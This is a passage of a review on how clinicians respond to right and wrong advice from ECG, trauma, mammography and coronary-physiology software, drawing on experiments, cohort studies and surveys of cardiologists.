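The trials of AI-guided care could not show what operators did with wrong values, because nobody knew which of the software's values were wrong. In experiments, researchers supply the wrong advice themselves. They give some clinicians a false diagnosis and others a true one or none, then count how many get the case right. This control makes the experiments less realistic. Most of the clinicians worked from a paper tracing or at a computer, and their mistakes harmed no patients.

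### Printed diagnoses on the electrocardiogram

ECG machines have printed a diagnosis alongside the tracing for decades, so researchers could study the effects of wrong advice long before hospitals had neural networks. In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had 30 residents, doctors in specialist training, read 23 ECGs with or without a computer diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses significantly influenced the residents, according to a summary of the study in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* by Novotny, Bond and colleagues.

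Southern and Arnsten also asked doctors what they would do next. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), they gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine the same short case and ECG. Some copies of the ECG had a false computer reading of acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and the others had no reading. According to Little White Coats' *Article review* (2010), a blog post about the study, the patient had chest pain and the false reading began with the words "ST elevation".

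With the false label, 30% of residents recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% without it (P = 0.01). Yet the label did not significantly change how they read the tracing. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those with the label wanted revascularisation, compared with 25% of those without it. The label seems to have made doctors more willing to act on a reading they would have reached anyway. A test of ECG interpretation alone would miss this effect, which matters for activation because the doctor has to both interpret the tracing and decide whether to call the team. Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG and gave nobody a correct label, so their experiment shows only the harm from a false one.

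At a hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, Novotny and colleagues had 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology, read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round the fellows saw no diagnosis. In another they saw a single proposed diagnosis, which was right for half of the ECGs and wrong for the other half. In the last they chose from four diagnoses, one of which was right. The study collected 9,000 readings in total.

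When the single diagnosis was right, the cardiology fellows accepted it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.13). *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), which apparently analyses the same readings, reports that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" in the two groups when the diagnosis was wrong. These drops are probably measured against readings with a right diagnosis rather than against unaided readings.

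The odds ratios in Novotny and colleagues' paper support this interpretation. The odds of a correct reading are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Compared with a wrong label, a right label multiplied these odds by 10.87, and no label multiplied them by only 1.40. If the reported drops are measured from the accuracy with a right label, the cardiology fellows read 51% of cases correctly with a wrong label (89.6% × 0.568). Multiplying the odds at 51% by 1.40 gives an accuracy of about 59% without a label.

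| Label on the tracing | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| No diagnosis (estimate) | 59% | 44% |
| Wrong diagnosis (estimate) | 51% | 36% |

By this rough estimate, a wrong label lowered each group's accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with reading alone, and a right one raised it by 31 to 44. This difference would explain why the fellows did better with a printed diagnosis than without one, even though half of the diagnoses were wrong. They could often recognise a right answer that they could not produce themselves. Consultant cardiologists presumably read far more than 59% of such tracings correctly, so they have less to gain from a right label.

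The fellows also did well when they had four diagnoses to choose from, and Novotny and colleagues suggest that ECG machines should print several. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the right answer was always among the four, which no real machine can guarantee, and because this round always came last, after the fellows had seen the same tracings twice.

None of these experiments tested what is now called AI. The machines that inspired them used conventional software, and in Brno the investigators replaced the machine's diagnoses with their own proposals. Doctors may trust a label more if they know it comes from a network with a sensitivity above 90%, or they may distrust it because they cannot see how the network works.

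Records from ordinary practice suggest that the acceptance rates are realistic, at least for conventional software. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had reported one of these irregular rhythms. The report was wrong for 89 patients, and doctors did not correct 36 of those errors (40%). Twelve patients received unnecessary blood thinners as a result. In the older study that Bittencourt cites, more than two thirds of the errors went uncorrected.

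### The same habit with good and bad software

Whether following advice helps depends on how often the clinician and the software are each right. Suppose that clinicians face 100 cases with two possible answers, such as calling the team or not calling it, and that they would get 70 right by themselves. The software is right in 24 of their 30 errors and wrong in 9 of the 70 cases they had right, so they disagree with it in 33 cases. If they switch to its answer in 60% of disagreements, whoever is right, the number of correct decisions is:

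70 + 0.6 × 24 − 0.6 × 9 = 79

Now suppose that the software is right in only 10 of their 30 errors and wrong in 35 of the 70 cases they had right:

70 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 35 = 55

The numbers are illustrative. The clinicians have the same skill and the same habit in both cases, but the first program alone is right in 85 cases out of 100 and the second in 45. Clinicians who switch regardless of which answer is right always end up with an accuracy between their own and the software's.

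To do better than both, they must switch more often when the software is right than when it is wrong. If they followed the software in 80% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, they would get 87 cases right with the first program and 71 with the second. Clinicians who can tell good advice from bad therefore do no worse with poor software than they would alone.

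One product can perform like the first program in most patients and like the second in a few. Queen of Hearts, for example, misses far more heart attacks in patients with left bundle branch block than in others. A doctor who has learned to trust its negative results on ordinary tracings may trust them in these patients too.

### The trauma experiment and its 816 decisions

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested clinicians under a time limit. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and critical care clinicians from six US health systems and excluded the decisions of one who could not play some of the videos. The other 34 each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children, chosen because the right treatment was hard to judge. In each case they decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical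 procedure, for a total of 816 decisions.

A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, which took 91 seconds on average. Participants could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the recording ended. In three cases, they had no support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, they had the same display and, after the recording ended, a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment.

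The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of running an AI, so that each participant would receive nine right ones and three wrong ones. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

| Support | Odds ratio for a correct decision, compared with no support (95% interval) | Correct, if settled during the recording | Correct, if settled afterwards |
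|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 64% | 68% |

Participants decided more accurately with a summary and a recommendation than with no support. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the summary alone and no support, or between the summary with and without a recommendation (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14). Participants took about the same time to decide in all three conditions.

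Mastrianni and colleagues attribute the gain to the recommendations challenging people's first decisions, but the timing suggests that this explains only part of it. The recommendations appeared after the recording, and in 134 of the 408 decisions the participant had already answered and moved on. Final answers given before a recommendation appeared were correct 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the same display when no recommendation was due to appear. Some of that gap arises because wrong early answers that participants later corrected no longer count as early.

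However, participants changed only 16 wrong answers to right ones after a recommendation appeared, and they changed at least two right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of at most 14. The overall gain over no support was at least 8 percentage points, or about 33 of 408 decisions, so these changes account for less than half of the gain. People who waited for the recommendation before answering may have added a few more right answers. The rest of the gain came from the summary, the mix of cases or chance.

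| What the participant did | Right recommendation (306 decisions) | Wrong recommendation (102 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept a right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Changed a wrong answer to a right one | 15 | 1 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
| Waited, then answered correctly | 29 | 6 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, or waited and answered wrongly | 18 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

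Participants abandoned only two of 31 right answers (6%) when the recommendation was wrong. But they also corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers (23%) when the recommendation was right. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem than automation bias in this experiment. In the example of 100 cases, switching at these rates would give 75 correct decisions with the good software and 70 with the bad, close to what the clinicians would achieve alone. The counts are small, so the rates are very approximate.

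One reason for the low rates is that participants had made up their minds early. In about half of the decisions, they chose their first answer after the ambulance report and first vital signs, before hearing the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11% of decisions. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations altogether, several because they thought the advice lacked nuance or because they did not know how the system was trained. Eighteen said they took the advice into account. An emergency doctor in this group found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think.

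### Time pressure and the order of advice

Every participant in the trauma experiment had the same kind of time limit, so the experiment cannot show how time pressure affected their use of advice. Novotny and colleagues set no time limit. The direct tests of time pressure, which Mastrianni and colleagues summarise, involved people who were not experts in the task.

Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task. Those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues showed the recommendation only after people had decided for themselves, and extra time made them more likely to accept it. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, which was the software's in Rastogi's study and their own in Cao's.

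If the same applies to cardiologists, time pressure will have opposite effects on different decisions. It should increase automation bias in the emergency department, where a doctor often sees the printed diagnosis together with the tracing, or before looking at it closely. A cardiologist assessing a second artery has usually watched the film and formed an opinion before the computed ratio appears, so time pressure should increase under-reliance. This inference comes from studies of tasks such as predicting students' results and estimating counts, and it needs testing on doctors.

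Designers can use the effect of order by hiding the advice until the clinician has made a provisional decision. In the experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review, this makes people less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. It therefore limits the harm from bad software but also reduces the benefit of good software. In the example of 100 cases, halving the switching rate from 60% to 30% would lower the number of correct decisions from 79 to 74.5 with the good software and raise it from 55 to 62.5 with the bad.

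In a medication task under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that people answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. Users also tend to rate systems that withhold advice as less useful.

The trauma experiment provides weak evidence that deciding before seeing the advice might protect against wrong recommendations. Participants who had already answered correctly almost always kept their answer when a wrong recommendation appeared. When participants waited and answered only after seeing a wrong recommendation, they got six of 12 decisions wrong. However, those who waited may have faced harder cases or known less about them, so the timing of their answers may not explain the difference.

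### Experience

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. The clearest figures come from a mammography experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

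| Experience of the radiologist | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The cardiology fellows in Brno had a smaller advantage over the other fellows, but they were also junior.

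Doctors with less experience also seem to override ECG software less often in practice. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 ECGs and found that doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the automated reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. The records do not show which changes were right, so the most senior doctors may have been more trusting or less inclined to alter minor wording.

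The same study found that doctors changed the machine's reading more often for ECGs recorded outside normal hours. One would expect the opposite if tired doctors simply accepted what the machine printed. But patients who need an ECG at night may have more complicated tracings, and the software may make more mistakes on them.

A clinician's experience may affect their willingness to object to AI advice as well as their ability to spot errors in it. A surgical resident told Mastrianni and colleagues that in a real emergency they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says", because they assumed its makers had trained it on the best standard. But the researchers found no association between being in training and the accuracy of decisions in their experiment.

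Wrong AI advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI, if the newsletter AI-Rx describes one trial correctly. Physicians with this training diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Average accuracy was 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions and 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower. The trial can't show whether training helped, because all the physicians had received it. The newsletter is also a weak source, and it reports the gap as 14 percentage points although its own figures give 11.6.

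### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, using AI predictions that they had deliberately biased. If software reports a blocked artery but highlights a normal part of the tracing, for example, a doctor can see that its reasoning is faulty. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were correct 61.7% of the time with the biased predictions and 63.9% when an explanation came with them. The improvement was not statistically significant, and both figures were below the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

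In other experiments, reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when the clinicians think the explanation is poor. Part of the inconsistency may come from what the explanations contain, since some list the most important findings and others state what would have changed the answer. People may also study an explanation only if the decision seems hard or important enough to justify the effort.

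An emergency procedure leaves little time to check advice. In earlier research, emergency physicians doubted that they would have time to read supporting literature shown beside a recommendation. A coloured outline on an OCT image is more practical because the operator can compare it with the artery wall at a glance. However, there is no equivalent way to spot a wrong assumption about flow in a computed pressure ratio.

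### Displayed confidence

Software could also display how certain its advice is, so that the doctor knows when to look harder. Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested this in *SPICED-ACS*, an online survey of 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff. Participants read 36 ECGs, each supposedly from a sweating 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. Twelve tracings showed a STEMI, 12 were normal and 12 were borderline. Most carried an invented "certainty index for a STEMI", a percentage that was low (0 to 20), medium (30 to 60) or high (80 to 100).

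By the paper's own counts, participants were less accurate with an index than without one, although the paper concludes that the index improved accuracy. They gave 1,868 correct answers in 2,535 readings with an index, or 74%. Subtracting these from the overall totals leaves 574 correct answers in 727 readings without one, or 79%. The ratio of 79 to 74 is 1.07, close to the reported odds ratio of 1.063 in favour of the index, so the comparison may have been reversed.

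The paper's odds ratios can be used to reconstruct the accuracy at each level of the index, and the resulting counts add up to the 1,868 correct answers.

| Index shown | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low | 815 | 81% |
| Medium | 906 | 75% |
| High | 814 | 65% |

A high index may have led people to see a STEMI that was not there, since two thirds of the tracings did not show one. But accuracy was about the same whether the index was right or wrong, which counts against this explanation because automation bias should have lowered accuracy when the index was wrong. Judging by the numbers of readings, only eight to ten tracings appeared at each level, so a few difficult ECGs with a high index could have produced the whole effect.

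The index was also ambiguous. A value of 10% could mean that the patient was unlikely to be having a STEMI or that the software's diagnosis was very uncertain, and a doctor should respond differently in the two cases. Any software that shows the doctor a single score for the probability of a blocked artery could cause the same confusion. The experiment is too weak to show that displaying certainty is harmful, but it does not support the belief that displaying certainty makes doctors safer.

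Clinicians' confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether they are right. In Brno, fellows rated their certainty from 1 to 10, and the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Wrong labels did cause some doubt. When cardiology fellows read a tracing correctly, their average confidence was 7.76 if the label was wrong and 8.40 if the label was right. Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the other fellows when their answers were dangerously wrong.

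### The OCT survey from EuroPCR 2026

This weak link between confidence and correctness matters when interpreting a survey of OCT users that Van der Zande and colleagues presented at the EuroPCR cardiology conference in May 2026. EMJ's *EuroPCR 2026* (2026) reports that 43 clinicians took part, 41 of them interventional cardiologists. They rated their confidence in using OCT for five purposes, including guiding stent placement, identifying the culprit lesion and finding why an earlier stent had failed. They then looked at hypothetical examples of AI-assisted images and rated their confidence again.

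Confidence rose for almost every purpose. Among experienced users, the increase was significant for stent failure, culprit lesions and high-risk plaque. Among users with little experience, it was significant for all five purposes, and their confidence afterwards no longer differed significantly from that of experienced users.

The survey did not measure whether operators' decisions were correct. The AI images were hypothetical, and the report mentions no wrong ones, so the survey cannot show whether the operators' confidence was justified. The investigators suggest that AI could narrow the gap in expertise, but the survey showed only a narrower gap in confidence. Added confidence could be useful if it encouraged more operators to use OCT where the guideline recommends it, but dangerous if newly appointed operators stopped asking colleagues about doubtful images. EMJ notes that further studies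 must find out whether it improves accuracy or patients' outcomes.

### From vignettes to a catheterisation team

The results apply best to the decision to activate the team. Southern and Arnsten gave their residents much the same task as a doctor in an emergency department, who looks at a tracing with a printed diagnosis, knows that the patient has chest pain and decides what to do. But the emergency doctor can also examine the patient, repeat the ECG or telephone a cardiologist, so some errors counted in the experiment would be caught in practice.

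Decisions inside the laboratory differ more. A good reader can find the evidence against a wrong ECG label in the tracing within seconds. But unless someone uses a pressure wire, an operator who doubts a computed ratio of 0.77 can only check it against a visual impression of the film, which is often wrong. Rejecting a wrong ratio may therefore be harder to justify than rejecting a wrong diagnosis was for the fellows in Brno.

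The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than good software gives. The advice was wrong half the time in the Brno round with single labels, 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment and 25% in the trauma experiment. FFRangio, by comparison, misclassified about 8% of arteries in FAST-FFR. If operators accepted wrong values at the rates seen in Brno (31 to 42%), they would follow two or three wrong results in every 100 patients.

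Operators might follow wrong advice more often than the survey participants did if, as Bittencourt argues, rare errors are harder to catch. The mammography results give reason for concern, since those radiologists saw ten right suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. But operators might also be more careful, because they are responsible for the patient on the table, while survey participants have little reason to work hard at a difficult case. None of the experiments described here measured how these two influences balance in a catheterisation laboratory.

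The trauma experiment comes closest to emergency conditions, because participants received information by voice under time pressure and had to decide before they felt sure. But they only had to listen and click, without steering a wire, and nobody else in the room could question their decisions or add to the noise. Even the shortest case allowed 103 seconds, which is longer than a team may have in the worst emergencies.

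## Observation and surveys of catheterisation teams

Experiments leave out interruptions such as ringing telephones and colleagues coming in with questions. Observational studies record how teams work under those conditions, and surveys record what cardiologists think or say they would do. The main observational studies cover procedures without AI, and nobody deliberately gave the teams wrong advice. These studies can still show how much attention an operator has left for checking a number, and how often operators reject one.

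### Interruptions and workload

Mahadevan, Cowan and colleagues (2020), in *Distractions in the cardiac catheterisation laboratory*, studied 194 procedures in three laboratories at a hospital in Portsmouth, England, over six weeks in 2018. The physiologist, who has the widest view of the room, used a form to record every distraction and how far it disrupted the work. After each procedure, the main operator rated its mental demand, time pressure, frustration and effort on a standard NASA workload questionnaire.

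The physiologists recorded 264 distractions in 106 of the procedures (55%). About 80% of the distractions were unrelated to the patient on the table. In their notes on the forms, the physiologists mentioned stock, breaks and finishing times. Staff from outside the room accounted for 60% of the interruptions. Procedures stopped completely for a moment 43 times, including nine times during emergencies. Eight of the ten primary PCIs were interrupted, between one and eight times each.

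Ten primary PCIs are too few for a reliable rate, and the overall count is probably low because the physiologists had their own work to do and the team knew about the study. In *A distractions capture tool for cardiac surgery and lung transplantation*, a trained observer attended every operation and the theatre team was not told about the study. Mahadevan and colleagues cite a different surgical study that counted about 12 interruptions per operation, and suggest that trained observers may explain part of the gap.

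Operators reported a higher workload in procedures with distractions, but the distractions may not have caused it. Long procedures tire operators and leave more time for distractions. About 42% of the distractions occurred in the 26 procedures that lasted longer than two hours, out of 189 with a recorded duration. The analysis examined one factor at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of distractions from that of procedure length. The study did not count errors or injuries.

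An interruption of only a few seconds can spoil a check. Psychological research cited by Mahadevan and colleagues found that people returning to a task may briefly forget which step they had just finished. If the telephone rings when a colleague in the control room is halfway through checking the artery's outline for a computed pressure ratio, they may come back to a number that looks final and assume that they had already confirmed it.

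Evidence on interruptions from other specialties is mixed. In one experiment, interrupted radiologists took 8 to 13% longer to read chest scans but made no more errors, while interrupted ear, nose and throat surgeons took longer on a simulated task and made more errors. An observational study of 40 emergency department doctors is more relevant to the decision to activate the catheterisation team. The doctors were interrupted during 11% of their tasks and did not return to 18.5% of those, so they left about one task in 50 unfinished. If the unfinished task is a second look at an ECG that the software has classified as negative, the omission may go unnoticed.

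Some interruptions are necessary. In Portsmouth, 14% were urgent, including discussions of patients with a possible STEMI. An ECG algorithm that sends its alarms to the laboratory would add to these calls, and a false alarm about a patient in an ambulance would distract the team from the patient on the table. Mahadevan and colleagues propose adopting aviation's "sterile cockpit" rule, which would ban unnecessary talk at critical stages. Conversations about stock would stop, but the team would still receive calls about new patients with a possible STEMI.

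### Colleagues who notice a problem

Other staff in the room could also catch a wrong value. A physiologist may see that the pressure trace has drifted, or a radiographer may see that two arteries overlap on the film used for the calculation. They must then tell the operator, who is usually more senior, at a moment when the operator can listen.

*A patient safety checklist for the cardiac catheterisation laboratory* (2015), an editorial by Cahill, Clarke and colleagues, argues that adverse events typically happen after team members miss chances to recognise and prevent them. This is expert opinion and gives no rate. The forms in the Portsmouth study had a category for communication difficulties, but not for a concern that someone kept to themselves. They had no separate category for monitor alarms, so the study cannot show how often alarms sounded or how often the team ignored them.

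How a result is communicated also affects what the operator can check. If a colleague runs the software in the control room and calls out "0.77", the operator hears the ratio without seeing the outline or the chosen frame, and cannot tell from the number whether the film was good or poor. Asking to see the analysis takes time and implies some doubt about the colleague's work, which may stop a newly appointed operator from asking.

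Consultants led 58% of the Portsmouth procedures, and fellows, who are doctors in advanced training, led almost all the rest. Mahadevan and colleagues cite earlier research in which distractions affected experienced operators less, although they did not test this themselves. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often. If both findings apply to cardiology, a junior operator on a busy night has less attention for checking the advice and is less likely to notice an error in it.

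### Pressure from treatment targets

A target for time to treatment limits how long a team can spend resolving doubts. Suppose an ambulance crew reaches a patient at two o'clock. Under the US guideline, the first device should be in the artery by half past three. If the patient reaches the table at three and the cardiologist needs 15 minutes to gain access and film the arteries, 15 minutes remain. Repeating an ECG or consulting a colleague for five minutes would use a third of that time.

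Hospital performance measures can give doctors a reason to accept a positive AI reading without much argument. NICE's measures, for example, cover patients who receive primary PCI. If a doctor spends ten minutes checking a doubtful ECG and the artery proves to be blocked, the delay appears in the hospital's figures. If the doctor calls the team and the artery proves to be open, the patient does not appear in them. A negative reading is more dangerous, because a patient whose doctor accepts it may never enter the primary PCI figures.

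Delay harms patients, but a short check adds little risk. According to the US guideline, risk rises by 7.5% for each half hour of delay. If that relationship is causal and steady, a five-minute delay would raise a 10% risk of death within a year to about 10.13%, or one additional death in 800 patients. A five-minute check would therefore be worth the delay if it prevented more than one death per 800 patients. The case for a check is weaker for a patient in shock, whose risk is much higher and may change by the minute.

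The Portsmouth study does not show whether operators skip checks to meet a target. Its workload questionnaire asked about time pressure, but Mahadevan and colleagues did not compare the answers with how close each procedure was to its target, or record which checks the team omitted. Even basic facts about strain on staff need more research. *Stress Management in Pre- and Postoperative Care Amongst Practitioners and Patients in Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory*, a study protocol without results, lists how stressful procedures are for practitioners among its research questions. The direct experiments on time pressure tested non-experts, so they cannot answer these questions.

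### How often operators treat against a measured FFR

Pressure wire use provides the best record of what operators do when a measurement conflicts with their visual assessment. The record covers thousands of real decisions, and researchers could follow the patients for years afterwards. However, pressure wires are not AI, and most of the patients were not emergency cases.

Sud, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Adherence to Fractional Flow Reserve Treatment Thresholds and Major Adverse Cardiac Events*, examined 9,106 patients in Ontario, Canada, whose cardiologists had measured FFR in a single artery. They excluded patients with a STEMI. Of the 2,693 patients with an FFR of 0.80 or below, 24.7% did not have PCI. Of the 6,413 with a higher FFR, 12.6% did. Cardiologists went against the usual threshold in about one patient in six.

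*Prognostic significance of compliance with fractional flow reserve guidance on diverse vessel-related clinical outcomes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,119 arteries in Beijing, where cardiologists left 35% of those with a low fractional flow reserve (FFR) untreated but stented only 3% of those with a higher one. In *Clinical assessment of resting full-cycle ratio and fractional flow reserve for coronary artery disease*, operators went against FFR in 23 of 277 narrowings, and 19 of those decisions were to stent.

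| Study | Ratio 0.80 or below, left untreated | Ratio above 0.80, treated |
|---|---|---|
| Sud and colleagues | 24.7% of 2,693 patients | 12.6% of 6,413 patients |
| Zhang and colleagues | 35% of arteries (183) | 3% of arteries (18) |
| *Clinical assessment of resting full-cycle ratio* | 4 narrowings, about 5% | 19 narrowings, about 10% |

In Ontario, patients did worse when their treatment did not follow the ratio, whether it was low or higher. Among those with a low ratio, 39.1% of patients who did not have PCI died, had a heart attack or unstable angina, or needed urgent repeat treatment within five years, compared with 31.5% of those who had PCI. Among those with a higher ratio, 33.3% of patients who had PCI and 24.4% of those who did not had one of these events. If PCI caused the second difference, there was about one extra event for every 11 patients who had PCI despite a higher ratio.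 Deaths did not differ significantly in either comparison.

Sud and colleagues used statistical weighting to make the groups similar in age, illness, symptoms and other recorded characteristics. They argue, correctly, that a preference for treating healthier patients could not explain why treated patients with a higher ratio did worse. But selection could have worked differently in the two groups. Cardiologists may have decided against a procedure for patients with a low ratio because they were frail, and may have stented patients with a higher ratio because their chest pain was especially convincing. Both habits would make going against the ratio look more harmful than it was.

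The results from Beijing are in the same direction but less certain. Over five years, 13.4% of the arteries where the treatment decision went against FFR and 7.8% of the others led to a cardiac death, a heart attack or unplanned repeat treatment in that artery. Repeat treatment accounted for most of the difference. Most of the arteries in the first group had a low ratio and no stent, while the comparison group included many mild narrowings. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at arteries with a low ratio, the difference was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

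### Good and bad reasons to reject a number

The records in these cohorts do not contain the operator's reasons, so they cannot be used to classify each decision as sound or mistaken. Sud and colleagues suggest several reasons that would be sound, including a lack of symptoms, other serious illness and the patient's own wishes. Disease spread along the whole artery can also lower the ratio without offering a good place for a stent. In Beijing, 54% of the arteries treated against FFR had a narrowing longer than 20 millimetres, compared with 37% of the others. Some apparent refusals may have been postponements, since the Ontario study counted patients who came back later for a planned stent as untreated.

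An operator may also reject one measurement because another contradicts it. Resting pressure ratios disagree with FFR in about 20% of patients, according to the review *Interpretation of Discordance Between Non-Hyperemic Pressure Ratios and Fractional Flow Reserve*. In *Impact of coronary revascularization on clinical outcomes in vessels with discordant results*, the two measurements conflicted in 212 of 992 arteries, and operators left 145 of the 212 untreated. The treated arteries later had fewer problems, so leaving these arteries untreated was not clearly safer. However, operators had chosen which arteries to treat, which may have affected the result.

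Pressure readings can also be wrong. The HALE-BOPP study, reported in *Clinical Outcome of FFR-Guided Revascularization Strategy of Coronary Lesions*, noted drift in the wire's signal in 12 of 1,662 measured arteries. Such drift is rare, but an operator who recognises it should distrust the pressure ratio. Changes in the small vessels during or soon after a heart attack are another reason for caution.

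Closeness to the threshold can explain at most half of the decisions to perform PCI despite a ratio above 0.80. Sud and colleagues suggest that operators may have been inclined to treat borderline ratios of 0.81 to 0.85, but the median ratio among these patients was 0.86 after weighting. Some of the decisions outside the borderline range may have had good clinical reasons, but measurement error near the cut-off cannot account for them.

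The wire record probably understates how often operators would reject software. An operator who passes a pressure wire has usually decided that the angiogram is not enough and wants the measurement. In HALE-BOPP, operators treated 760 arteries on the basis of the angiogram without measuring FFR, so no FFR result could conflict with their judgement. Software that calculates a ratio for every angiogram would give unrequested advice to operators who are already confident. They also know that the wire is the reference standard and the software's ratio is an estimate of it.

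These studies mostly measure under-reliance, because they treat the pressure-wire reading as correct. They cannot show how often an operator would follow a wrong computed ratio. But they show that a reading from a trusted instrument does not by itself determine the operator's decision, even without the time pressure of an emergency.

### What cardiologists say they would do with a computed ratio

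In *Stepwise Assessment of Computational Coronary Physiology and Plaque Vulnerability*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked 87 interventional cardiologists in China to view films of up to 25 intermediate narrowings on a website and decide from the films alone whether to treat each one. The cardiologists then saw a ratio computed by a newer version of QFR and decided again. They made 1,975 such pairs of decisions.

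Before participants saw the ratio, 614 of their decisions (31.1%) conflicted with it. Afterwards, 300 (15.2%) did. The published totals imply that participants changed 365 decisions to agree with the ratio and 51 to disagree with it. They switched in about 59% of the initial conflicts, close to the 60% assumed in the earlier example of 100 cases.

Participants were more willing to drop a planned treatment because of the ratio than to add an unplanned one. The same totals show that they abandoned at least 71% of the planned treatments that the ratio did not support, but added at most 40% of the unplanned treatments that it did support. If operators behave this way with patients, a wrongly high ratio would change more decisions than a wrongly low one. A wrongly high ratio would leave an artery untreated, and nothing would look wrong at the end of the procedure.

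As with the wire, participants went against the computed ratio more often near the cut-off. They did so in 27.5% of decisions when the ratio was between 0.75 and 0.85, compared with 6.8% outside that range. Experience made no clear difference to how often they changed their minds after seeing the ratio.

After respondents saw OCT images of the same arteries, they changed 526 decisions from drugs alone to a stent or surgery, and only 38 the other way. The proportion planned for a procedure rose from 30.2% to 54.9%. Detailed images of plaque seem to make procedures more attractive, but nobody followed these patients to see whether the added procedures would have helped. One author co-founded Pulse Medical, which makes the software used in the survey.

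It is easier to change a survey answer than a plan for a patient on the table. Survey participants had no time limit, did not know how much symptoms limited the patient, and were told to ignore cost. Li and colleagues report that 8% of treatment decisions in FAVOR III China went against QFR. This figure is lower than the survey's, but the difference may reflect the trial's protocol and the mix of narrowings more than a difference between what clinicians say and what they do.

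Another cohort study, *Visual-physiological concordance and target vessel outcomes*, found that operators had stented 38 of 180 arteries (21.1%) with a computed ratio that did not indicate a significant loss of flow. They stented more often when the artery looked narrower on the angiogram. These cases show operators overriding the ratio only if they saw it before deciding to stent. If analysts calculated it later, the 21.1% measures disagreement between the operators' visual judgement and the software.

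### The 2026 survey of Italian cardiologists

*A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists* (Biondi-Zoccai, Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues, 2026) is based on 129 replies to 5,636 invitations sent in July 2026, a response rate of about 2.3%. Some addresses came from databases such as PubMed, so many recipients may not have qualified, and the response rate among interventional cardiologists could have been higher. Even so, people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and nearly a third of respondents directed a laboratory or department, so the results describe an engaged and rather senior group.

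Of the respondents, 77.5% had used AI, but mostly for work away from the patient. More than half used it for research and data analysis, compared with 20.2% for imaging inside the artery and 13.2% for assessing whether a narrowing limits blood flow. An earlier survey cited by Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues also found that cardiologists saw the greatest benefit in mental and administrative tasks.

Of the respondents, 49.6% reported good or high trust in AI and 35.7% reported moderate trust. These answers are hard to apply to a procedure because the question covered AI in general. Someone who trusts a chatbot to summarise articles could give the same answer as someone who trusts a computed pressure ratio. In response to a more specific question, 60.5% said they would be comfortable using AI recommendations under a physician's supervision.

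Uncertainty about who would be legally responsible for an AI error was the most common barrier, chosen by 45.0% of respondents. The most common condition for adoption, chosen by 58.9%, was that the physician could confirm, change or disregard the advice. Fear of liability could affect that decision in either direction, although the survey included no question about this. An operator might follow a doubtful recommendation because the record would show if they ignored it, or reject good advice because they would have to answer for any mistake the software made.

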